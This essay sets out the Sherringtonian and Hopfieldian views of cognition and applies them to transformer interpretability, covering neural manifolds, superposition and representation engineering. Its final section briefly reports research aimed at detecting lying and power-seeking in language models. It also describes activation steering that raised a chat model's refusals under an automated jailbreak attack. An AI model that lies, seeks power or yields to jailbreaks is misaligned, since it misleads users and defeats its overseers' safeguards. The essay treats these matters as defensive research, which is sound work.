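# Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views of cognition as templates for interpretability

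## Neurons, populations and transformer activations

The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views differ on where an explanation of cognition should start. The Sherringtonian view starts from specific neurons and the connections between them, while the Hopfieldian view starts from spaces of representations, which whole populations of neurons realize together, and from movement within or between those spaces. Proponents of both views accept that a brain has both wiring and patterns of activity. Researchers now also ask which of the two an explanation of an artificial neural network should start from.

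The Sherringtonian view is named after the English physiologist Charles Sherrington, for his work on reflexes, which are involuntary movements. According to the Nobel Foundation's page *Sir Charles Sherrington*, signals from the nerves pass through the spinal cord and brain and give rise to outgoing signals that move the muscles. An anatomist can trace the circuits involved. The Hopfieldian view is named after the American physicist John Hopfield, for the network he described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). In this network, many simple neurons produce memory collectively. Given a large enough fragment of a stored pattern, the network settles into the whole pattern.

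### Firing rates and tuning curves

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other cells by electrical pulses. In Hopfield's summary of the biology, most neurons produce a train of pulses when the voltage across their membrane stays well above its resting value. The number of pulses per second, called the firing rate, rises with the voltage until it levels off. This rate, averaged over a short time, often carries the information that one neuron sends to another. When it does, a modeller can ignore the timing of single pulses.

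A synapse is the junction where one neuron's pulses act on another. Synapses differ in strength, and some excite the receiving cell while others inhibit it. *Moving boundaries* (Bialek, 2024) traces the usual simplification to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Each neuron in that model multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. Modellers call these strengths weights, and the "wiring" of such a model is the full list of its weights.

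To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter varies something and records the firing rate. The result is a tuning curve, which *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) defines as the firing rate as a function of one or more task variables. If the experimenter varies the angle of a stimulus, for example, the curve for a neuron in the primary visual cortex looks like a bell. The neuron fires most at its preferred angle and less as the stimulus tilts away from it. In many other brain regions, a single neuron often responds to a mixture of several variables (mixed selectivity), and each variable affects many neurons. This makes a neuron-by-neuron catalogue of tuning curves hard to read, which is one reason to look at many neurons at once.

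### State space and manifolds

*Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* (Westheimer, 2026) builds up the idea of a state space one neuron at a time. The firing rate of one neuron at one moment is a point on a line, the rates of two neurons are a point on a plane, and the rates of *n* neurons are a point in a space of *n* dimensions. This state space has one axis per neuron, and the point is the state of the population, which moves when the rates change. In Hopfield's network, each stored memory is an attractor, a point to which the state moves from anywhere in the surrounding region and where it then stays.

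Three neurons are enough to show why the idea is useful. Suppose that each of them responds to the direction in which an animal's head points, with preferred directions of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and that the rate of neuron *i*, in pulses per second, is

*r*ᵢ = 10 + 10 cos(θ − θᵢ),

where θ is the direction of the head and θᵢ the neuron's preferred direction. When the head points to 0 degrees the three rates are 20, 5 and 5. At 60 degrees they are 15, 15 and 0, and at 180 degrees they are 0, 15 and 15. Each neuron on its own can fire at any rate from 0 to 20, so one might expect the state to turn up anywhere in a cube. But the state (20, 20, 20) never occurs, because no head direction produces it. All three rates depend on the same angle, which correlates them, and in this example they always add up to 30. As the head turns through a full circle, the state travels once around a ring inside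 the cube.

The ring is a neural manifold, which is the set of points in state space that the activity visits. Langdon and colleagues attribute the correlations behind such structures to constraints imposed by the network's connections, and neuroscientists have been interested in manifolds partly because they may offer clues to those connections. Some neuroscientists give the word a stronger meaning. In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich and Narain treat a manifold as a biological entity, made up of the collective states *possible* for a population given its connectivity and the animal's behaviour. Westheimer warns that conclusions drawn from a manifold hold only for the recorded neurons, which are usually a small sample. The weaker meaning is the safer starting point because it requires no assumptions about unobserved states.

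"Dimension" can mean several things here. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate them as follows:

- The ambient dimension is the number of axes of the state space, which is the number of neurons. In the example it is three.
- The embedding dimension is the number of straight dimensions needed to contain the manifold. The example ring lies flat in the plane where the rates sum to 30, so it needs two.
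- The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a position on the manifold. For any ring this is one, the angle.

With narrower tuning curves, the three rates would no longer add up to a constant. The ring would then bend out of its plane and need a third straight dimension, though one angle would still describe it. Jazayeri and Ostojic review recordings of a real ring that bends this way. The activity of head-direction cells in mice, during both foraging and REM sleep, formed a ring shaped "much like a twisted elastic band". The ring encoded a single variable but took up far more than one straight dimension.

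Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common tool for measuring dimensionality, measures only the embedding dimension. It finds the straight directions along which the data vary most, and researchers count how many of these they need to cover some share of the variance, often 80 percent. Chung and Abbott (2021) explain in *Neural population geometry* that PCA finds the flat space containing a curved surface, while finding the surface itself requires nonlinear methods. A claim that a brain area is "low-dimensional" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of dimension the researchers counted.

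Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the population carries, while the embedding dimension reflects how other areas can use it. They start from the simplest way to read a population, a weighted sum of its firing rates, which is a projection of the population's state onto one direction. If a manifold spreads over many embedding dimensions, different directions can pick out different variables without interference, but too much spread makes it harder to generalize to new situations. They concede that direct evidence for this kind of readout in the brain is lacking. An experimenter's ability to decode a variable with a weighted sum does not show that the brain decodes it that way.

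### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any information-processing system. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example of a cash register, the problem is addition, and the rules of arithmetic explain why the order of the items doesn't affect the bill. The algorithm might be to add column by column and carry, and the implementation might be cogs or a chip. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both brains and language models. It places the study of circuits and the study of population activity together on the implementation level, so the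 Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views do not simply correspond to two of Marr's levels.

### Inside a transformer

Transformers are the artificial neural networks behind today's large language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later research has adopted. An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020), and each layer adds its output to what is already there. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Finally, an unembedding step converts the total into a score for every token that could come next.

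Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted mixture of what it extracts from their residual streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. Its units are called neurons, and they resemble the simplified neuron of 1943. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and contributes to the vector that the MLP adds back to the stream.

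Much of the vocabulary of state spaces carries over directly to transformers. A network's weights, which are set during training and then normally stay fixed, correspond to synaptic strengths. Its activations, the values its units take on a particular input, correspond to firing rates. An activation vector lists these values at one place in the network. Like the state of a neural population, it is a point in a space, and Chung and Abbott use the term "neural state space" for both kinds of space.

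The axes of the residual stream do not correspond to neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. No coordinate is special, so there is little point in asking what coordinate 512 represents. The question makes more sense for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes their axes special.

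The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With that ratio, about 100 neurons per dimension have added their output to the stream by halfway through a 50-layer model.

### Features and superposition

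How can so much information share so little room? The usual answer begins with the notion of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take features to be directions in activation space. If feature 1 has direction *W*₁ and is present with strength *x*₁, and likewise for the others, the activation vector is the sum

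*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty were separate directions. The definition of a feature is less settled. The paper considers three definitions and uses the third, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. It notes that this definition is slightly circular.

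A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a final step that sets negative values to zero. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

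Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each neighbour. It also produces a signal of −0.81 on each of the two farther directions, but the final step removes these negative signals. The false signal of 0.31 does little harm when two features seldom occur together, but becomes harmful when they often do.

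Superposition also explains the common observation that many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. This resembles mixed selectivity in the brain, and "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) notes the similarity to population codes in neuroscience. It also says that how far the results of toy models extend to real networks is very unclear.

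Some quantities still do not fit on a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in the current line, which it needs to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six dimensions. This was true even though a weighted sum of the residual stream predicts the count almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The curve's intrinsic dimension is one and its embedding dimension about six, as with the twisted ring in the mouse. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with overlapping tuning curves that together cover the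 curve. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in the brains of mice that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Replacing the activity within the six-dimensional space with the average for a different count changed where the model predicted a line break, which indicates that the model uses the curve to make this prediction.

Manifolds in language models can have more than one intrinsic dimension. A position on the celestial sphere, for example, takes two coordinates to specify. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) found that the positions of stars and other objects on this sphere could be read from the residual stream in six of seven open models, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

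Averaging makes such pictures tidier than the underlying activity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) plots tuning curves for features in Google's Gemma models and cautions that the averages for successive values can form a clean curve even when the activations for individual tokens scatter widely around it. Activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku also show some scatter. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the character count from single activation vectors were typically off by about five characters.

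## The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views defined

The philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer set out the two views in 2021. They thought many neuroscientists already worked from one or the other without saying so. They define cognition as computation over representations that produces adaptive behaviour, and they use "representation" in a strict sense that excludes many sensory and motor signals.

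### Levels of explanation

Barack and Krakauer introduce the disagreement with the example of a ball breaking a window. The ball's velocity and momentum explain the break, and so does the brittleness of the glass. The throw explains the velocity, and the molecular structure of the glass explains the brittleness. The physiology of throwing and the way the glass was made explain these in turn. Velocity and brittleness are first-level explainers of the break, the throw and the molecular structure are second-level explainers, and so on.

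The ranking depends on the question. If someone asks why the ball was moving so fast, the throw is a first-level explainer. Explaining the velocity well does not make the throw a first-level explainer of the *break*. Its lower rank there does not make it unimportant, since without the throw the ball would not have been moving fast.

In the Sherringtonian view, individual neurons and their detailed connections are the first-level explainers of cognition. In the Hopfieldian view, the first-level explainers are properties of neural spaces, and neurons and connections explain, at a second level, why the spaces have those properties. Both views accept that circuits and manifolds exist but disagree about which explain cognition at the first level, so discovering a new circuit or manifold does not by itself favour either view.

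The window example leaves it somewhat unclear how to decide which facts are first-level. "A child threw a ball at it" is a good answer to the question of why the window broke. One natural test is to hold the supposed first-level facts fixed and ask whether anything else still matters. Once the ball's velocity and momentum and the brittleness of the glass are fixed, it doesn't matter who threw the ball. Barack and Krakauer come close to this test when they point out that a trajectory through state space looks the same whichever neurons an experimenter samples from the population. But sampling other neurons changes the measurement and leaves the wiring as it was, so it doesn't show that a differently wired brain would follow the same trajectory. They also make the stronger claim that swapping neurons in and out would leave the population's work unchanged, which needs separate evidence.

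### Algorithm and implementation

Both views help explain cognition at two of Marr's three levels, the algorithmic and the implementational. The contrast between them does not depend on the third, computational level, which concerns the problem the organism has to solve.

| | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
|---|---|---|
| Sherringtonian view | Nodes with weighted connections; each node transforms the signals it receives and passes on the result | Specific neurons, synapses, neurotransmitters and pathways |
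| Hopfieldian view | Representational spaces; movement within a space or transformation of one space into another | Neural spaces, which researchers measure through the massed activity of many neurons |

The half-centre model of rhythmic movement belongs in the upper left cell of the table. It has two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one for the muscles that bend a limb and one for those that extend it. The model specifies which nodes connect to which, but a machine with the same connections would fit it equally well. The Sherringtonian view is therefore more than a preference for biological detail. Such detail enters at the implementational level, for example in accounts of fear and anxiety that trace distinct pathways through the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain.

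In the Hopfieldian view, an algorithmic description of reaching might map a target's position relative to the eye onto the upper arm and forearm angles needed to reach it. The computation is the transformation of one space into the other. At the implementational level, researchers record many neurons at once and plot their joint activity. When a monkey is about to reach for something, the neural population in its premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, passes through much the same sequence of states on every trial.

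This scheme differs from that of Ku, Campbell and colleagues, who place both circuits and population activity at the implementation level. If Barack and Krakauer are right, a system without any cells can still have a Sherringtonian explanation, provided that the explanation is in terms of its nodes and weights. In a Sherringtonian algorithm, individual nodes carry the representations, while in a Hopfieldian one, a representation is a region of the space.

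### From moving dots to a decision

Barack and Krakauer illustrate the Sherringtonian view with research on how monkeys judge motion. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together while the rest move at random. It reports the direction of the drift by making a saccade (a rapid eye movement) to one of two targets. The experimenter makes the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together.

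The explanation follows a chain of brain areas. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, respond to the speed and direction of motion, and some prefer rightward and others leftward motion. They project to the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in the parietal cortex, where firing rates climb as the evidence comes in and peak just before the saccade. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003), in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, turned this chain into the computational model that Barack and Krakauer use. If *m*_R and *m*_L are the firing rates of the right- and left-preferring MT neurons, and *b* is a baseline, the two competing groups in LIP compute

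*E*_R(*t*) = *b* + the sum over time of (*m*_R − *m*_L),

*E*_L(*t*) = *b* + the sum over time of (*m*_L − *m*_R).

The first total to reach a threshold determines the saccade. Suppose the threshold is 5 units above the baseline. With strong rightward motion and rates of 25 and 15 pulses per second, the rightward total gains 10 units per second and reaches the threshold in half a second. With weak motion and rates of 21 and 19, it gains only 2 units per second and takes two and a half seconds. Real firing rates are noisy, and when the difference between them is small, noise is more likely to push the wrong total to the threshold first. The model therefore correctly predicts that decisions about weak motion are slower and less accurate.

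In this explanation, neurons with known preferences perform each step, and their connections determine the order of the steps. A Hopfieldian would say of the same monkey that a single MT neuron matters because it belongs to a population whose state represents the speed and direction of the motion. Many LIP neurons show no accumulation of evidence on their own, but their combined activity does. A review, *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, also reports that population activity in LIP reflects the accumulation better than individual neurons do.

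LIP's causal contribution has been hard to establish. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced LIP in one hemisphere of four monkeys, two of which judged moving dots and two of which judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. Two earlier studies had found little or no effect, perhaps because they silenced a smaller part of the area. Other neurons evidently took over, so the chain from MT through LIP to a saccade cannot be the only route. This counts against that particular chain more than against the Sherringtonian view, which is compatible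 with parallel pathways in the circuit.

Michael Shadlen, a co-author of both studies, has since helped describe LIP in terms that fit either view. In the usual task, the monkey uses a single saccade to report both what it has decided and when it finished deciding. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target, which switched off the dots, and later looked at one of two targets to report the direction. They recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions and trained two decoders, programs that read information from a weighted sum of firing rates. One detected that the first saccade was imminent, and the other predicted the choice. Each decoder's weights define a direction in state space, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with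 average cosines of 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other.

So and colleagues also found that of the neurons contributing to either direction, only 14 percent in one monkey and 27 percent in the other contributed to both. They read this as a sign of largely separate groups of neurons, each tied to its own action. But the overlap was no smaller than random assignment of neurons would produce, which shows only that the two sets of weights are unrelated, not that each group has a dedicated job. Even so, from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, fluctuations in the "what" signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" signal. A Hopfieldian can explain the monkey's behaviour by movement along the two directions, but a Sherringtonian would want to know which connections carry the influence from one group to the other, and the recordings do not trace them.

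### Dimensionality and errors in a memory task

Barack and Krakauer illustrate the Hopfieldian view with a 2013 analysis by Rigotti and colleagues of recordings from two monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in succession, with a delay after each. The first object came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three. In the recognition task, the monkey then saw another sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two from the original sequence in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

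Many of the 237 recorded neurons had mixed selectivity. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C. Mixed selectivity is linear if a neuron's response is a sum of separate responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise.

The difference matters for any neuron that takes a weighted sum of the population's activity and compares it with a threshold. Let *a* and *b* be two task variables that can each be 0 or 1, and suppose that this readout neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1, which is the exclusive-or problem. If the population contains only neurons that respond to *a*, to *b* or to *a* + *b*, no choice of weights will work. Adding a neuron that responds to the product *ab* solves the problem, because *a* + *b*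 − 2*ab* equals 1 when the readout neuron should fire and 0 otherwise. This nonlinear neuron adds a dimension to the set of activity patterns, whereas the linear neuron *a* + *b* does not, because its rate is a linear combination of the other two neurons' rates.

Rigotti and colleagues wanted the embedding dimension of the condition averages, which noise makes hard to measure directly. They therefore counted how many ways of dividing the conditions into two classes a linear classifier could learn, and took the logarithm:

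*d* = log₂ *N*,

where *N* is the number of such divisions. With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible divisions. During the second delay, the recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, while simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable produced fewer than eight. The estimate rests on some reconstruction. The researchers combined neurons recorded at different times, and to study populations larger than 237 they made extra neurons by relabelling the objects in real recordings.

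They then compared correct and incorrect trials in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons that had enough error trials. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials could identify both objects just as well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part instead. They hypothesize that errors occur when nonlinear mixing weakens and the neurons that read the population can no longer produce the right response.

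This explanation relies on a property that no single neuron has, so Barack and Krakauer consider it unavailable to the Sherringtonian view. Individual neurons still play a role at a lower level, where their nonlinear responses explain why the dimensionality is high. However, the evidence is correlational, because nobody lowered the dimensionality to test whether the monkeys would then fail.

Researchers can also look for a related effect in single cells. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine two cues to decide whether to turn left or right, an exclusive-or problem like the one above. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried on average 86 percent less information about the correct combination on error trials than on correct ones. A Sherringtonian could use this result to ask which inputs to the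 cells had failed. Both views can therefore explain errors that accompany weaker mixed selectivity, but the Hopfieldian explanation depends on the further claim that the dimensionality of the whole population accounts for the errors.

### Distinctions that resemble this one

Many summaries reduce the contrast to one between single neurons and populations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) presents the Hopfieldian view as the population-level alternative to a "single-neuron view" and connects its rise to devices that record many neurons at once. Similarly, the abstract for *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), a workshop at which both Barack and Krakauer spoke, contrasts representational spaces with the actions of single neurons.

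Barack and Krakauer reject this reading as too shallow, since nobody ever thought that one retinal cell could capture a visual scene. They instead discuss what they call the neuron+ doctrine, which holds that individual cells *and their interconnections* explain cognition. The opposing population+ doctrine holds that populations explain it, and that although these consist of individual neurons, the specific connections between them are irrelevant at the first level. Both doctrines allow for single neurons and populations. Mazurek and colleagues built their model, the showcase example of the Sherringtonian view, from "ensembles of neurons", and a laboratory that records a thousand neurons at once may be trying to work out a circuit.

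*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) comes closer, treating the shift from single neurons to populations as its own lesson from the history of neuroscience. It labels the two views "circuit" and "representation". These labels are handy but can mislead, because the nodes of a Sherringtonian circuit also carry representations.

Another related distinction is between localized and distributed computation. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) identifies the Sherringtonian view with localized computation and the Hopfieldian view with distributed computation, and suggests that the tension between them may dissolve. Its method follows the routes that signals can take through a network over one connection, two connections and so on. Purely local connections add up to many parallel routes, so processing can look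 distributed, and it looks localized where the routes converge on particular nodes. This is a useful account of *where* processing happens, but a Sherringtonian can accept all of it and add that the connections, from which the method calculates the routes, are the first-level explainers. Nor does a Hopfieldian have to believe every function is spread across the brain. A neural space can belong to a single region, and Barack and Krakauer even allow that single neurons might realize a representational space.

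The contrast is also distinct from the dispute between reduction and emergence, though the two are easy to confuse. A Sherringtonian may hope to derive every population phenomenon from connections between cells. Success would not refute the Hopfieldian view, because Hopfieldians already accept that neurons and wiring explain neural spaces, just as the molecular structure of glass explains its brittleness. Sherringtonian explanations can also involve emergence. In the half-centre model, a standard Sherringtonian explanation, the rhythm emerges from the mutual inhibition of two groups of neurons, neither of which produces it alone.

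### Two hard cases

Hopfield's network is a population code built entirely from specified connections. As Bialek describes it, all the other neurons drive each neuron's activity, and the learning rule strengthens synapses between neurons that are active at the same time. A network of four neurons is enough to show why the two views are difficult to separate. Each neuron is either active (+1) or inactive (−1), and the stored memory is (+1, +1, −1, −1). The learning rule gives a weight of +1 to each pair of neurons that are in the same state in the memory and −1 to each pair in opposite states. If the network starts from (+1, −1, −1, −1), in which the second neuron is wrong, that neuron's weighted input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it switches on. The inputs to the other three neurons have the same signs as their present states, so those neurons don't change, and the network recovers the memory.

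For a Sherringtonian, this calculation is the explanation. The second neuron switched on because of its connections to the other three, and "attractor" is a convenient name for the result of many such steps. A Hopfieldian would say that the network recovered the memory because it started in the region from which states move to that attractor, and would use the weights to explain why the attractor is there. An explanation is therefore not Hopfieldian just because the network has an attractor, even if the network is Hopfield's.

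Changing the weights partly shows how much the wiring matters. If the connection between the first two neurons falls from 1 to 0.5, the second neuron's input is 2.5 and the network still recovers the memory. If every weight changes sign, the input becomes −3 and recovery fails. Recovery here therefore depends on the overall pattern of the weights rather than their exact strengths. This fits the view of Hopfieldians who leave connections to the second level, but it doesn't support ignoring connections altogether. Bialek also describes a circuit in which Hopfield and David Tank chose the connections so that its stable states represent solutions to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Because the connections were designed to fit the problem, a Sherringtonian account of the circuit is especially natural. A Hopfieldian would still explain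 how the circuit finds a route by the movement of its state toward a stable point.

The opposite difficulty arises when one cell, or a few, dominate a population. LIP comes close to this in the standard motion task. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* points out that averaging firing rates over many trials hides the random variation that may explain why a monkey chooses differently on similar trials. Simultaneous recordings from hundreds of neurons can reveal the course of a single decision, and So and colleagues report that a small, identifiable pool of neurons dominates this signal. These neurons respond to the part of the visual field containing the chosen target.

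Barack and Krakauer allow for such "keystone" cells on the Hopfieldian view. On that view, the cells matter because they move the state of the population, and their own inputs and outputs become important only when someone asks why the population moved as it did. On the Sherringtonian view, the cells' connections explain the decision, and the population's trajectory follows from what the cells do. If a single cell dominates, the trajectory is little more than that cell's firing rate over time, and the two descriptions of the activity are almost the same. The views would still differ on whether the cell's connections belong in the first-level explanation. An experimenter could silence the cell and drive others so that the population followed the same trajectory. If the monkey then made the same decision, the result would favour the Hopfieldian classification. If the decision failed because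 only the silenced cell had the necessary connections to the neurons that control the eyes, it would favour the Sherringtonian one.

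## How representation engineering adopted the distinction

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used the contrast between the two views to argue for representation engineering (RepE), in which researchers read and change high-level concepts, such as honesty, through a network's activation vectors without first tracing circuits. They contrasted RepE with mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network by finding its internal parts and how they interact. One of their aims was to develop methods that could already detect and reduce lying, power-seeking and other dangerous behaviour in language models.

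### Four premises

The argument runs through their introduction, their discussion of earlier research and an appendix. Put in order, its premises are:

1. Mechanistic interpretability explains networks by neurons and the connections between them, which makes it Sherringtonian.
2. The Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but has struggled with complex cognition, where the Hopfieldian view has done better.
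3. Some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which does not fit a purely circuit-based account.
4. Complex systems have emergent phenomena, which deserve study at their own level.

Zou and colleagues conclude that representations should be the main unit of analysis.

The first two premises form an argument by analogy. If the Sherringtonian view has struggled with the brain, research that shares its assumptions may struggle with language models. But neuroscientists had not agreed on the second premise. In August 2023, shortly before the paper appeared, Lin and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the two views could merge, whether the Hopfieldian view should absorb the other, or whether both should remain as complementary perspectives. The analogy also depends on why the Sherringtonian view struggled. If the trouble was missing data, it need not recur in language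 models. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, researchers know every parameter of such a model, can read all its activations at once and can run long chains of interventions quickly.

In their appendix, Zou and colleagues list what they associate with each approach:

| Bottom-up (mechanistic interpretability) | Top-down (representation reading) |
|---|---|
| Putting parts together | Taking a whole apart |
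| Small pieces | Large pieces |
| Neurons, circuits and mechanisms | Representations |
| The brain and its biology | The mind and its psychology |
| Explanations by mechanism | Explanations by function |
| Find small mechanisms and combine them to solve larger problems | Divide a large problem into smaller ones by finding subsystems |
| Small scale | Large scale |

The table combines several contrasts that don't always occur together. Its last row is about scale, the row above it is about the order in which researchers work, and the fifth row is about kinds of explanation. Only the third row closely matches Barack and Krakauer's distinction. Their Hopfieldian view has a neurobiological component, the recorded activity of neural populations, and their Sherringtonian view allows whole brain areas as nodes. A researcher could also work top-down, dividing a large-scale behaviour into subtasks,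 and still end with a circuit, which is a Sherringtonian result.

Zou and colleagues write that there should be research on both mechanisms and representations, and that scientists can "build staircases" between the bottom level and the top, a phrase they credit to the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. In the appendix, they accept that one could in principle derive a network's representations from the interactions of its neurons, much as one could understand a program from its assembly code, but they object that this is often not useful. In the main text, they call it unlikely that circuits can fully explain neural networks "even in principle". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "circuit" means something much narrower than interacting neurons. The appendix version is more defensible and closer to the view of Barack and Krakauer, who leave neurons and wiring a role as second-level explainers.

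### From paired prompts to a reading vector

The basic method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps. Zou and colleagues compare it to brain imaging. The Center for AI Safety, where several of them worked, compares it to an MRI scan on its *Representation Engineering* page.

The first step is to choose stimuli that differ in the concept of interest and put each one into a template. For truthfulness, the template presents a question with an answer, asks the model to consider how truthful the answer is, and ends just before the model would give its judgment. For what Zou and colleagues call a function, such as honesty, the template pairs the same text with opposite instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one.

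The second step is to record activation vectors at one layer. For a concept, the researchers by default record at the last token of the template, where the model is about to predict its verdict. For a function, they record at every token of the response, because the model carries out the function throughout.

In the third step, they arrange the vectors in pairs, usually between 5 and 128 of them. If *h*(*s*) is the vector recorded for stimulus *s*, each pair gives a difference

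*d* = *h*(*s*₁) − *h*(*s*₂),

which they normalize. They then apply PCA to all the differences. The first principal component, along which they vary most, is the reading vector *v*. To measure the concept in a new input *x*, they calculate the dot product *h*(*x*) · *v*.

In the procedure for functions, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. This helps because PCA normally subtracts the average, which can remove the direction the differences share. Suppose that four "honest minus dishonest" differences are (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). They all point mainly along the first axis, so that is the direction of interest, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves variation only along the second axis. Reversing alternate signs gives (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1). These differences average to zero and vary most along the first axis, so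 the reading vector is (1, 0).

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it finds the direction without labels. It still needs some labelled examples to choose the layer and to establish which end of the direction means "true", which PCA does not determine. In one test, they used 25 labelled examples for these two purposes. They also report that a small fraction of runs do much worse than average, when the stimuli happen to share a superficial feature and the first component captures that instead.

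### Changing activations, and four kinds of test

The same vector can serve to change the model's behaviour. If *R* is the activation vector at some layer, the two simplest operations are

*R*′ = *R* ± *cv* (adding or subtracting the vector, with strength *c*),

*R*′ = *R* − (*R* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v* (projecting it out).

If *R* = (2, 5) in the example above, its score on the reading vector is 2. Adding 4*v* gives (6, 5), and projecting *v* out gives (0, 5), which has a score of 0. A third operation adds *v* if the score is positive and subtracts it if the score is negative, which moves the score further from zero. Zou and colleagues used this operation to make the chat model Vicuna-13B more sensitive to harmful instructions. Under an automated attack designed to defeat its safety training, the model refused 16 percent of harmful instructions. The operation raised this to 83 percent, while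 the share of harmless instructions the model followed fell from 98 to 92 percent.

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" proposes four kinds of test for what a reading vector has captured. A correlation test checks whether the vector predicts the concept on new data. A manipulation test strengthens or suppresses the activity and looks for an effect on behaviour. A termination test removes the activity and measures how much performance falls, as in studies of brain lesions, to find out whether the activity is necessary. A recovery test removes the concept completely and then restores only the identified activity, to find out whether that activity is sufficient.

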